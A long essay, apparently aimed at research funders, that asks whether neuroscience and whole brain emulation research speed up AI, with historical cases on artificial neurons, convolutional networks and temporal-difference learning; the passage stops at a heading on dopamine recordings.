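# Does Advancing Neuroscience Speed Up AI?

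## What would it mean for neuroscience to speed up AI?

Neuroscience is the study of nervous systems, and artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do work people do by thinking. Researchers in the two fields have exchanged ideas since at least 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that networks of idealised neurons could carry out logic. This exchange matters to funders deciding whether to support research on whole brain emulation, which aims to build a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would, even over long periods. Supporters hope that an emulated person would be a safer form of advanced AI than a machine designed from scratch, or would help people build such machines safely. But emulation research is also research on how brains produce intelligence, and AI developers can read it, so funding it might bring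 advanced AI sooner without making it safer.

People sympathetic to whole brain emulation are unsure whether speeding it up would be good overall. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, shares this uncertainty. It gives two reasons for hope, which are that people have long experience of understanding human minds and that an emulation might keep human motives. Its reasons for worry include the risk that the scanning data could teach researchers enough neuroscience to build a less safe kind of AI.

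Most of the money would go to laboratory work. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* names three capabilities that human brain emulation requires: recording brain activity, reconstructing the brain's wiring, and building digital models from both kinds of data. Only a few hundred researchers worldwide work on emulation.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The case for such a grant rests on differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that they arrive in a safer order. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. He argued that bans are unreliable. If a technology has large commercial potential and needs neither rare materials nor large factories, somebody will probably develop it even if others agree not to, and a single breach of a ban on the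 most destructive technologies could be fatal. But people can affect how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. In biotechnology, he advised promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics and delaying biological weapons.

In that paper, Bostrom wanted superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to come before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help manage the dangers of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would hardly help with the dangers of superintelligence. He allowed one main exception. If it mattered to reach superintelligence by emulating, or "uploading," human minds, then nanotechnology might be worth having early, since it would make uploading much easier.

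Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* frames the principle as one of relative timing. Some technologies depend on others, as telescopes depend on clear glass, and some replace others, as petroleum products replaced whale oil. A funder can use these connections by bringing forward a technology that makes another safer, defends against it or takes its place. Emulation would be a substitute of this kind. But if a grant brings forward both emulation and the AI it was supposed to precede by three years, their relative timing hasn't changed, and everyone has three years less to prepare.

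The principle is hard to apply. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) raises several doubts about Bostrom's passage. Nielsen thinks Bostrom is too dismissive of bans, because a ban, like a lock, can be worth having even if it won't stop the most determined people. The larger problem is deciding which technologies count as protective. A shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive, yet many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's proposed shield would make an American first strike more likely. People Nielsen has talked to disagree about brain-computer interfaces, which link a brain directly to a machine. Some think they are obviously protective because they could help people keep pace with AI, while others see an obvious danger that companies or governments could use them to influence minds. Opinion also shifts over time; Bostrom's paper listed superintelligence itself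 among the technologies worth promoting, and Nielsen suspects that few people would now agree. He advises re-evaluating such judgements regularly and getting the evaluations from independent sources.

Sandbrink et al (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, a restatement addressed partly to philanthropic funders, say that in practice somebody has to foresee what a technology will do and somebody has to be able to change the timing of its arrival. They judge that both are sometimes possible. The mathematician John von Neumann was gloomier in a 1955 essay on surviving technology, which *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes at length. He held that technologies and the sciences beneath them are too intertwined for anyone to hold back one harmful branch. Brain research is a fair test of that claim, because the same experiments could serve both the technology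 a funder wants and the one the funder fears.

### Three routes to human-level AI

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares three routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. The table takes its list of requirements from this paper. Today's large language models belong in the first row.

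| Route | How people would build it | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| De novo AI | Programmers devise the algorithms from scratch | Computer hardware; AI research |
| Brain-inspired AI, also called neuromorphic AI | Researchers study the brain and borrow some of its working principles | Computer hardware; neuroscience, especially a conceptual understanding of how the brain works |
| Whole brain emulation | Researchers scan one person's brain, turn the scan into a model and run it | Probably more hardware; neuroscience, especially knowledge of the details; probably nanoscale probes that can study living synapses |

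The boundaries are soft. A simulation of a generic human brain, copied from nobody in particular, would fall somewhere between brain-inspired AI and emulation.

The two lower rows overlap, which is a problem for funders. Neuroscience that helps emulation will often also help brain-inspired AI, which Eth, following Bostrom, ranks as the least safe of the three. Brain-inspired AI would be messier than a machine designed from scratch, and so harder to align with human values, and it would lack the compassion and other values that an emulation would keep from the person scanned. Eth therefore favours work on emulation only where it speeds up emulation significantly more than brain-inspired AI. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* says that people worried about AI have traditionally thought emulation desirable but unrealistic for much the same reason. *A case that whole brain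 emulation research is net harmful* goes further and argues that usable partial emulations would come first.

Connectomes and learning rules are different kinds of knowledge about nervous systems. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons in its most common form, and its connectome is in essence a list of how many synapses each neuron makes onto each other neuron. A learning rule describes how experience changes those connections. A simple rule would slightly strengthen the synapse between two neurons whenever one fires just before the other. For example, if a dog hears a bell before each meal, a neuron that responds to the bell fires shortly before a neuron that triggers salivation. Under this rule, the synapse between them grows stronger with each meal, and eventually the bell alone makes the dog salivate.

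Researchers can have a complete map of an animal's neural wiring, its connectome, without knowing the rules by which it learns. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that they have had the worm's connectome for nearly four decades and still cannot emulate the worm faithfully. According to the essay, emulating longer-term behaviour also requires knowing how a neuron of a given type, in a given state, changes over minutes, hours or days after given inputs. An emulation without that knowledge might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form new memories. The difference also matters to AI developers, because a connectome describes how one animal's wiring turned out, while a learning rule is a general procedure that could in principle run in a machine wired quite differently.

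### Inspiration and acceleration

People who claim that neuroscience drives AI usually mean that it gives AI researchers ideas. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis et al. (2017) argued that there are a vast number of possible designs for general AI, but probably few that work. They concluded that engineers should study the brain, because it is the only existing proof that such intelligence is possible. They expected ideas from neuroscience to both speed up and guide AI research.

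Neuroscience can inspire AI without speeding it up. In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Gershman (2024) accepts that biological inspiration will always be loose, since nobody could copy every detail and trying to would probably be a mistake. But loose inspiration may mean nothing. Almost any network of simple connected units is "inspired by the brain" in some sense, and that alone does not show that neuroscience helped anyone build anything sooner.

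The measure that matters to a funder is counterfactual acceleration, which is how much earlier an AI capability arrives because of a given piece of research. Suppose engineers read about a learning rule in the brain and build it into a system in 2030. If mathematicians would have derived the same rule in 2031, the brain research brought the capability forward by about a year, no matter how much credit the engineers give it. If another team already had an equally good rule, the research didn't speed up anything. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* separates past innovations in the same way, into those where neuroscience was a direct causal input and those that engineering or mathematics would plausibly have produced anyway.

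Neuroscience can also speed up AI without inspiring new algorithms. Gershman describes a pattern of convergence, in which engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists later find evidence of it in the brain. That evidence is a clue that the algorithm is on the right track, which might save engineers time when choosing among several candidates.

Since participants' memories and textbook accounts tend to run these things together, each historical case needs the same four checks:

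1. Did the finding about the brain come before the AI method?
2. Did the people who devised the method cite the finding?
3. Which biological details did they keep, and which did they drop?
4. Did others reach the method without the finding?

Publication dates are the easiest evidence to collect. A neuroscience finding published after an AI method cannot have supplied the idea for it, although it may have persuaded people to keep working on the method by showing that the brain does something similar. An earlier date is weak evidence of influence by itself, because many things come before any invention.

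Citations help narrow down which findings might have influenced an invention. A reference in the original paper shows that the inventors knew of the finding, and a detailed discussion suggests that they used it. But citations can overstate influence, because researchers can add respectable references after the work is done, or understate it, because researchers can absorb ideas from teachers and colleagues without citing anyone.

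The details that carry over from brain to machine are better evidence of neuroscience's contribution. Gershman argues that researchers need a computational theory to decide which features of a neuron matter, because the data alone don't reveal the principles. Such theories, including information theory, have often come from outside biology. So if a method works because of a feature that its inventors added for convenience and that the brain lacks, engineering deserves more of the credit than if they had taken that feature from the brain.

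Asking whether others would have invented the same method comes closest to measuring counterfactual acceleration, but it is the hardest check to run, because nobody needs to reinvent a method once it is public. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers indirect evidence from science and patents. A 1966 survey of scientists implies that other researchers reach the result first on roughly 2.5% of projects. In structural biology, where records are unusually complete, more than one team independently worked out the structures of 2.9% of the proteins studied between 1999 and 2017. If an abandoned idea has a 2 to 3% chance each year of occurring to somebody else who publishes it, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is 54 to 67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰), so most such ideas would still be unpublished.

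Ideas that are visibly important tend to be rediscovered sooner, because more people pursue them. Clancy illustrates this with a 10% yearly chance of rediscovery, which cuts the probability of a twenty-year gap to 12%. At a constant 10%, the average wait for a second discoverer is ten years, compared with forty at 2.5%, and that wait limits how much time the first discovery can have saved. A first discovery can therefore save the most time when an idea's importance shows only in retrospect. But these rates come from rivals within one field, in a period when people did all the searching. They may be a poor guide to how soon an engineer would work out mathematically what a biologist found by experiment.

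### From a grant to an earlier capability

The four checks apply to past cases. For a grant not yet made, the same reasoning gives four steps, any of which can fail: the money has to produce a finding, the finding has to yield a usable principle, AI developers have to adopt the principle, and its adoption has to make some capability arrive sooner.

Funding research may not produce the intended finding. The Blue Brain project set out in 2005 to simulate brain tissue, and the European Union's Human Brain Project later took up related goals with roughly €1 billion over a decade. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), Blue Brain advanced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected. A grant may also pay for work that another funder would have supported a year later, in which case it only brings the work forward by a year.

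A neuroscience finding may not advance AI. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies a shortage of good experimental data, ahead of hardware and algorithms, as the main barrier to better brain models, so a well-aimed grant would pay for a lot of brain recording and mapping. To use that data in AI, researchers would still have to extract a principle simple enough to program.

Developers may then ignore the principle. Gershman gives the example of computer chips that imitate the brain's irregular electrical spikes and use dramatically less energy than ordinary chips. The wider AI field has not made the same commitment to biological realism, because non-biological options are more convenient and effective. A cautious funder might try to stop developers from using a principle by keeping sensitive results secret. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*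 quotes von Neumann's view that such secrecy lasted perhaps half a decade.

AI developers may adopt a principle from neuroscience without speeding up AI. A method that lets a network learn from fewer examples helps little if developers already have more examples than they need, and replacing a method with a slightly better one helps only slightly.

The chain can be written as a product. If p₁ to p₄ are the chances that each link holds, given that the ones before it did, and T is the time gained when all four hold, then

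expected acceleration = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × T.

If, purely for illustration, each link has a 50% chance of holding, the whole chain holds one time in sixteen, and a finding that would gain two years has an expected effect of about six weeks. Fifteen in sixteen such grants would gain nothing, and the remaining one would gain the full two years. How much sooner AI would arrive because of a real grant depends on the values of those five terms.

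## Did artificial neural networks and machine vision come from studying the brain?

They did in part. The people who invented artificial neural networks were trying to model real neurons, and the first convolutional network, the type that dominated image recognition in the 2010s, took its layout from recordings of cats' brains. But biology alone didn't make either invention practical. Networks with several layers needed a training method from mathematics, and convolutional networks relied on an assumption about images that the biology contradicts.

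### The artificial neuron

In 1943 McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Pitts, a logician, described the neuron as a device that either fires or stays silent. It fires when enough of its excitatory inputs are active at once and no inhibitory input is active. Later versions gave each connection its own strength, or weight, which leads to the standard textbook unit:

y = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ, and y = 0 otherwise.

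The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, θ is the threshold and y is the output. A positive weight stands for an excitatory synapse and a negative weight for an inhibitory one. With two inputs, weights of 1 and a threshold of 2, the unit fires only when both inputs are active, so it computes logical AND. Lowering the threshold to 1 makes it compute OR.

McCulloch and Pitts took three things from biology: many inputs converge on one cell, some excite it and others inhibit it, and it fires fully or not at all. They left out the cell's shape, its chemistry and most of its timing. AI researchers still leave out a great deal. Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018) points out that they represent a synapse with a single number, while a synapse in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, contains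 a network of hundreds of types of molecules.

The 1943 model neurons could not learn. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a synapse grows stronger when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, which would explain how a dog learns to salivate at a bell. The simplest form of the rule is Δw = ηxy, where Δw is the change in the connection's weight, x and y are the activities of the two neurons, and η sets the speed of learning. Hebb had no direct evidence from synapses. Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported lasting strengthening of synapses in the rabbit brain in 1973, when engineers had already been building learning networks for more than a decade.

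Frank Rosenblatt, also a psychologist, introduced the perceptron in 1958. It learned from correction. In the form that textbooks now give, a trainer shows the unit an example, compares its output y with the right answer t, and changes each weight by

Δwᵢ = η(t − y)xᵢ.

If the unit doesn't fire when it should have, t − y is 1, so the weights of all the active inputs rise and the unit is more likely to fire next time. If it fires wrongly, those weights fall. Hassabis et al. regard the ideas of Hebb and Rosenblatt as a foundation of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers.

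Both the dates and the citations support the artificial neuron's origin in neuroscience. Physiologists knew about all-or-nothing firing well before 1943. McCulloch and Pitts called their paper *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, and Rosenblatt's title presented the perceptron as a model of how the brain stores information. They kept few biological details, but those details make up nearly all of the artificial neuron.

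The evidence is more mixed on whether neural networks would have been invented without neuroscience. In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher combined four measurements of iris flowers into the weighted sum that best separated two species. A single artificial neuron compares such a sum with a cut-off, so statisticians had nearly invented the unit without help from neuroscience. But they had much less reason to connect thousands of these units and expect intelligence to result. Stanford HAI traces that idea to neuroscience, where it became established only about a century ago, after a debate between the anatomists Camillo Golgi and Santiago Ramón y Cajal. The idea is probably biology's largest contribution to neural networks, though nobody knows when engineers would have thought of it themselves.

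### Training networks with several layers

A single unit cannot compute some very simple functions, such as firing only when exactly one of two inputs is active. It has to fire for either input alone, so w₁ ≥ θ and w₂ ≥ θ. It must not fire when neither is active, so θ > 0. But then w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ > θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs are active. Two layers can compute this function if one unit in the first layer computes OR, another computes AND, and a unit in the second layer fires when the OR unit is active and the AND unit is not.

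Rosenblatt's rule cannot train the units in the middle of such a network, because nobody supplies the right answers for them. Backpropagation can. The programmer defines an error E for the network's final output, and the algorithm works out how a small change in each weight would alter that error. For a weight w that affects a middle unit's output h, which in turn affects the final output y, the chain rule of calculus gives

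∂E/∂w = ∂E/∂y × ∂y/∂h × ∂h/∂w.

The algorithm works backwards from the output, reusing each layer's result for the layer before it, and then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) traces the basic idea of backpropagation to the control theory literature of the early 1960s, long before David Rumelhart and others popularised it for neural networks in the 1980s. The idea did not come from brain recordings. Hassabis et al do link it to brain science through the people involved, because a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists was first to appreciate what backpropagation meant for understanding intelligence. That helped the method spread, but it isn't evidence that data about brains produced it.

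Backpropagation even required engineers to give up a feature borrowed from biology, the threshold unit, whose output jumps from 0 to 1. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves that output unchanged, so the algorithm has no slope to follow. LeCun and colleagues used a smooth S-shaped curve instead. One can still read the smooth output as a neuron's firing rate, so the departure from biology is only partial. But brains may not use backpropagation at all. Stanford HAI says it is unclear how the brain decides which of its roughly 100 trillion synapses to correct after a mistake, since each synapse can respond only to information physically available to it.

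### What Hubel and Wiesel recorded

Machine vision has a closer link to particular experiments. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, recounts that the cells did not respond to circular spots. One day in 1958, as they inserted a slide with a black dot into their instrument, a cell "went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the faint shadow of the slide's edge, not the dot.

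Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, recorded from cells in the visual cortex of forty anaesthetised cats while shining patterns of white light on a screen in front of each cat. A cell's receptive field is the part of the visual field where light affects it. The cells they called simple respond best to a bar or edge at a particular angle and position. Complex cells also respond best to a particular angle but are much less sensitive to exact position.

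They proposed a wiring scheme to explain the difference. In this scheme, a simple cell combines inputs from cells whose small receptive fields lie along a line, and a complex cell pools the outputs of several simple cells with the same preferred angle. xcorr's *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021) credits it with four features of modern convolutional networks: local receptive fields, selective responses, pooling, and the repetition of these steps in a hierarchy. The article credits two others, feature maps and weight sharing, to the engineer Kunihiko Fukushima.

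### From the neocognitron to reading zip codes

Fukushima, who worked at the Japanese broadcaster NHK's research laboratories, wanted to understand the brain by building a model of it. His earlier network, the cognitron, treated a pattern as a different one if it appeared in a different position. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) fixed this with alternating layers of "S-cells" and "C-cells", which he modelled on simple and complex cells. Each S-cell responds to a feature in one small patch of the image, and each C-cell responds if at least one S-cell in its group is strongly active. When a pattern shifts slightly, a different S-cell responds but the same C-cell stays active. After several pairs of these layers, the cells in the last layer respond to a shape wherever it appears.

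The scheme works only if the S-cells in a group all detect the same feature. Fukushima therefore arranged them in planes, now called feature maps, and gave every cell in a plane the same weights, applied at a different position in the input. During learning, the program chose an S-cell that responded strongly to a pattern, strengthened the connections from its active inputs, and copied the change to every other cell in the plane.

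He acknowledged that it was "not known" whether real synapses organise themselves in this way. To support the idea, he cited experiments on fish and amphibians in which nerve fibres from the eye grow back in an orderly arrangement. Those experiments show that neighbouring points on the retina connect to neighbouring points in the brain, but not that the connections have identical strengths. He also conceded that Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy did not hold in its original form, because some complex cells receive input directly from the relay station that feeds simple cells.

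Backpropagation turned this design into a useful product. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network trained at AT&T Bell Laboratories on 7,291 handwritten digits from American zip codes and 2,549 printed digits. The network had two layers of feature maps, each followed by a layer that averaged neighbouring outputs. It misclassified 3.4% of 2,707 test digits. Rejecting the least certain 5.7% lowered the error rate to 1%. A later version read millions of cheques for banks.

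Le Cun and colleagues justified the layout by what the task required. A fully connected network would have far too many parameters to generalise well from the examples, so they restricted it using what they knew about shapes. Combining local features is known to help in recognising shapes, and a detector that is useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful elsewhere. They called the layout "reminiscent" of the neocognitron and credited weight sharing to Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. They cited no experiments on brains.

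### Separating local connections from shared weights

The first layer of this network shows how much each idea contributed. Its input was a 28 by 28 grid of pixels, or 784 inputs, and each of its feature maps was a 24 by 24 grid of units. The real network had four maps. With eight, the layer would have 8 × 24 × 24 = 4,608 units. Each unit has one weight per input plus a bias, an adjustable number that takes the place of the threshold.

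| Design | Calculation | Parameters to learn |
|---|---|---:|
| Every unit connects to the whole image | 4,608 × (784 + 1) | 3,617,280 |
| Every unit connects to its own 5 by 5 patch | 4,608 × (25 + 1) | 119,808 |
| As above, and all units in a map share their weights | 8 × (25 + 1) | 208 |

Local connections cut the number of parameters by a factor of 30, and weight sharing cuts the remainder by a factor of 576. By that measure weight sharing contributed more, although local connections remove more parameters in total. Local connections have a biological precedent in the receptive fields of real cells, but exact weight sharing has no biological precedent.

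Parameter counts are only a proxy for performance, but a 1989 experiment by LeCun, which xcorr highlights, comes close to testing local connections and weight sharing separately. LeCun trained several small networks on 320 images of digits and tested them on 160 others. A fully connected network with one hidden layer got 87.0% right. A network with two hidden layers and local connections got 88.5%, a gain of about two images. Sharing weights in the first hidden layer raised the score to 94.0%, and sharing them in both raised it to 98.4%. The test favoured weight sharing, because LeCun had made the images by placing each drawing in four different positions. Still, nearly all of the improvement came after he added weight sharing, which had no biological precedent.

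### Gershman's objection

Gershman accepts that studies of the visual system inspired convolutional networks, but argues that the networks contradicted the data from the start. The receptive fields in a convolutional layer are shifted copies of one another, whereas Hubel and Wiesel had already reported in 1959 that the receptive fields of simple cells vary. Some had long narrow centres with large areas on either side, others had large centres with slit-shaped sides, and many were lopsided. Their sizes ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of visual angle. Fukushima also left out these cells' sensitivity to motion and their preference for one eye or the other. Gershman concludes that the least biological assumption, that receptive fields are shifted copies, proved very important in practice because it allowed engineers to share weights.

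A convolutional network can accommodate some of this variation. Each convolutional layer contains several feature maps, so units with differently shaped receptive fields can sit side by side at every location. Finding cells with differently shaped fields does not show that any one shape is missing elsewhere in the visual field. The variation in size is harder to accommodate, because all the units in a typical layer have receptive fields of the same size. Hubel and Wiesel's later work is stronger evidence for Gershman. In 1974 they showed that receptive fields grow steadily larger away from the centre of gaze, in a paper that Fukushima did not cite.

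xcorr takes a middle position, calling weight sharing a crude approximation of how the visual cortex is laid out. If cells connect locally and more or less at random, similar detectors will turn up in many places. If the images reaching each place are also statistically alike, learning will make the detectors more alike still. But they are not fully alike, since the ground looks different from the sky and hands tend to appear in the lower half of the visual field. On this account biology offers a precedent for repeating similar detectors across an image, though not for making them identical. Stanford HAI's claim that the brain's orderly map of the retina led to convolution is therefore too generous, because such a map implies local connections and no more.

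Later practice also favours the engineers' contribution, weight sharing, which has no biological precedent. xcorr argues that weight sharing matters most when data are scarce, and notes that vision transformers, a newer type of network, recognise objects well without being convolutional. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and lets each patch draw on information from any other, even in the first layer, but it still applies the same weights to every patch. With more data, engineers relaxed the restriction to local connections, which does have a biological precedent, but kept weight sharing.

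### How much time did the biology save?

The dates and citations support the view that neuroscience influenced convolutional networks. Hubel and Wiesel's experiments came about two decades before the neocognitron, and Fukushima built his paper around them. LeCun and colleagues wrote in a 1998 paper that simple and complex cells had inspired the pairing of feature detection with pooling. The evidence that local connections came from neuroscience is weaker, because the same paper traces them to the perceptron in the early 1960s, at almost the same time as Hubel and Wiesel's discovery. However, physiologists had described local receptive fields in the retina by 1940. Fukushima kept local fields, pooling and hierarchy from the biology, dropped much of the variation between cells, and added exact weight sharing.

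Other researchers arrived at parts of the design in ways that didn't require biology. *Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1988) describes simulations in which restricting the receptive fields of the middle units improved how well a network handled new examples. The explanation was mathematical. The restriction lowers the network's entropy, which is roughly the range of different functions it could compute. Lee Giles (1996), in an email headed *Re: shift invariance*, described networks with tolerance to shifts, changes of size and rotation built into their equations, and called the general idea old. Speech researchers shared weights across time so that a network could detect the same sound whenever it occurred. This work suggests that by the late 1980s engineers had most of the parts and a good reason to combine them. It doesn't prove that somebody would have assembled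 the whole design without Fukushima, and some of these people may have known his work.

The best reply to Gershman is that a cue can be inaccurate and still save years of search. If workable designs are as rare as Hassabis et al. believe, even a rough idea of where to look is valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers have twenty plausible ways to restrict a network, that only one works, and that testing each takes six months. A team trying them one at a time in random order would need 10.5 attempts on average, or a little over five years. If a loose analogy with the visual cortex rules out ten of the designs that don't work, the average falls to 5.5 attempts, which saves two and a half years even if the analogy is wrong about every detail of the receptive fields.

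The analogy saves less time when more people search or when each test is faster. If ten teams split the same twenty designs, it saves three months. In 1989 the field was small and one full training run took Le Cun and colleagues about three days on a workstation, so a good hint probably saved more time then than it would now.

Saving years in the search for a design also doesn't necessarily bring a capability forward by as many years. Convolutional networks came to dominate computer vision only after 2012, when researchers had much faster processors and far more labelled images. If the neocognitron saved engineers five years of searching in the 1980s, but they then waited two decades for hardware and data, capable machine vision may have arrived hardly any sooner.

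## Did reinforcement learning come from studying animals and their brains?

Reinforcement learning owes a good deal to experiments on animal behaviour and very little to recordings from animal brains. It is the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The AI company DeepMind used it to build its Go-playing programs, and developers also use it to train large language models. One of its central algorithms, temporal-difference learning, developed from a model of animal conditioning that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published in 1981. Neuroscientists later found what looks like the same algorithm in the brain, but by then AI researchers had been using it for years.

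### What conditioning experiments showed

Hebb's rule suggests that a dog learns to salivate at a bell simply because the bell and the food occur close together. Experiments in the 1960s showed that this isn't enough. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes an effect called blocking. A rat learns that food follows a light. The experimenter then presents the light together with a sound, and food follows as before. The sound has now come before food many times, yet the rat's behaviour shows that it expects nothing from the sound. The light already predicted the food, so the sound added no information.

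In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into an equation:

ΔV = α(λ − ΣV).

V is the strength of the association between one cue and the reward, ΣV is the total for all the cues present, λ is the strength the reward can support, and α sets the speed of learning. If the light already has a strength of 1 and λ is 1, the term in brackets is zero and the sound gains no strength.

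*A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning* (Sutton and Barto, 1987) notes that this rule is nearly identical to one that the engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had already published in 1960 for training artificial neurons. The rule is also close to Rosenblatt's rule for the perceptron, except that it compares the target with the weighted sum before any threshold is applied. So AI researchers did not need psychology to discover learning from errors.

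But the Rescorla-Wagner rule treats each trial as a single event, so it cannot account for the strong effect that the delay between cue and reward has on learning. It also cannot explain second-order conditioning. Suppose a dog has learned that a bell predicts food, and a light then comes on before the bell, with no food afterwards. The dog starts to salivate at the light. Under the rule, however, the light should come to predict the absence of food, because λ is zero in these trials and ΣV is positive.

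### How temporal-difference learning works

Temporal-difference learning handles both problems by correcting each prediction with the next one. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gives the example of a forecaster who estimates every day whether it will rain on Saturday. On Monday the estimate is 50%, and on Tuesday it is 75%. A conventional method waits until Saturday to find out whether Monday's estimate was too low. A temporal-difference method raises the estimate for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's estimate is made. This takes less memory, because the program doesn't have to store the whole week, and Sutton argued that it also learns faster from the same experience.

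When the thing to predict is future reward, the error at time t is

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t).

Here r(t) is the reward that arrives, V(t) is the current prediction of all future reward, and V(t+1) is the next prediction. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The algorithm then adds αδ(t) to V(t), where α is again the speed of learning.

Suppose that a cue appears, a short pause follows, and then a drop of juice worth 1 arrives. Call the prediction during the cue C and the prediction during the pause D. Both start at zero. The cue comes at unpredictable moments, so the prediction just before it stays at zero. With γ = 1, the error is C when the cue appears, D − C when the pause begins and 1 − D when the juice arrives. With α = 0.5, the algorithm closes half of each gap as it goes:

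| Trial | Error when the cue appears | Error when the pause begins | Error when the juice arrives |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The errors in each row add up to 1, so learning moves the surprise from the juice to the cue without shrinking it. If the juice fails to arrive on the eleventh trial, the error at that moment is 0 − D, or about −1. The method also explains second-order conditioning. If a light now comes before the cue, the predicted reward jumps when the cue appears. That jump is a positive error, so the light gains value even without juice.

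### Did the animals or the engineering come first?

Gershman thinks that studies of animal learning inspired temporal-difference learning only in a fairly weak sense. He compares Sutton and Barto's 1981 paper on conditioning with a book chapter they published in 1990. Both drew on largely the same experiments, but only the chapter used the algorithm. If the data had been a powerful source of inspiration, he argues, Sutton and Barto would have found the algorithm in 1981. Instead, it came from years of work on exactly what problem a reward-seeking machine has to solve, and the answer then improved their model of animals.

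The 1981 model was closer to the final algorithm than this comparison suggests. As Sutton and Barto restated it in 1987, each connection changes in proportion to the difference between the unit's current output and its output a moment earlier, which is already a temporal difference. The model lacked a separate term for reward, so only the start and end of a reward affected learning. When the cue and the reward ended together, as they do in many standard experiments, the model failed to learn that the cue predicted the reward.

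Sutton and Barto repaired the conditioning model with a slightly altered version of an algorithm from their engineering work, the adaptive heuristic critic. In 1983 they and Charles Anderson had used it to balance a pole, in a task where the only feedback was a penalty when the pole fell. The critic learned to predict the penalty, and its predictions gave the controller a signal of poor performance before the pole fell. Gershman is right that engineering supplied what the conditioning model lacked, but Sutton and Barto described the critic as closely related to their 1981 model, so the engineering solution also had roots in the study of animals.

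The roots of reinforcement learning included a hypothesis about neurons, but no recordings of them. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, recalls that the research began as a project to assess an idea of Harry Klopf, a physiologist working for the US Air Force. Klopf proposed that each neuron is a hedonist that seeks a local form of pleasure and avoids a local form of pain. In 1911, the psychologist Edward Thorndike had stated the law of effect, which holds that animals tend to repeat responses that lead to satisfaction. Klopf essentially applied this law to single cells.

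Engineers had reached similar methods without studying animals. Sutton names Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 as the earliest use of temporal differences. The program adjusted its score for each board position using the score of the next. Samuel made no reference to animal learning, and according to Barto, the researchers did not fully appreciate the connection with Samuel's work at first. Most of the mathematics also existed in control theory. In the 1950s Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, which rests on the condition that the value of a situation equals the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next situation. The temporal-difference error measures how far predictions depart from that condition. In 1989 Barto, Sutton and Watkins made the link between such learning rules and dynamic programming explicit in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*.

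So the main ingredients were available by 1960, but almost three decades passed before Sutton studied the method on its own and proved that it works in important special cases. Barto says this was because AI researchers had largely stopped studying learning by trial and error. Alan Turing had sketched a machine that learned from pleasure and pain in 1948, and a few others built such systems in the 1950s. Most researchers then turned to error correction, in which a teacher supplies the right answer, and often didn't notice that this was a different kind of learning. Klopf's hypothesis and the psychology behind it led Barto and Sutton back to trial-and-error learning.

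The best reply to Gershman is that psychology gave two engineers a reason to work on a problem that most of their colleagues had dropped, even though it did not give them a finished algorithm. I can only guess how much time this saved. I would be surprised if it saved more than a decade, because Ian Witten had published a similar learning method for controllers in 1977, and Paul Werbos was also trying to combine dynamic programming with learning around then.

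Little of reinforcement learning came from studying brains. Hassabis et al credit neuroscience with stimulating its emergence, but they define neuroscience to include psychology. ACM, the computing society that gave Barto and Sutton its 2024 Turing Award, also described the technology as partly inspired by neuroscience. Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017) give a more exact account in *AI and Neuroscience*, a post on DeepMind's website. They say that the original idea came from psychological theories of animal learning, that machine learning researchers developed it, and that the results then helped to explain the brain. The distinction matters to anyone funding brain scans or recordings, because Pavlov and Thorndike studied animal learning without either.

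### The dopamine recordings

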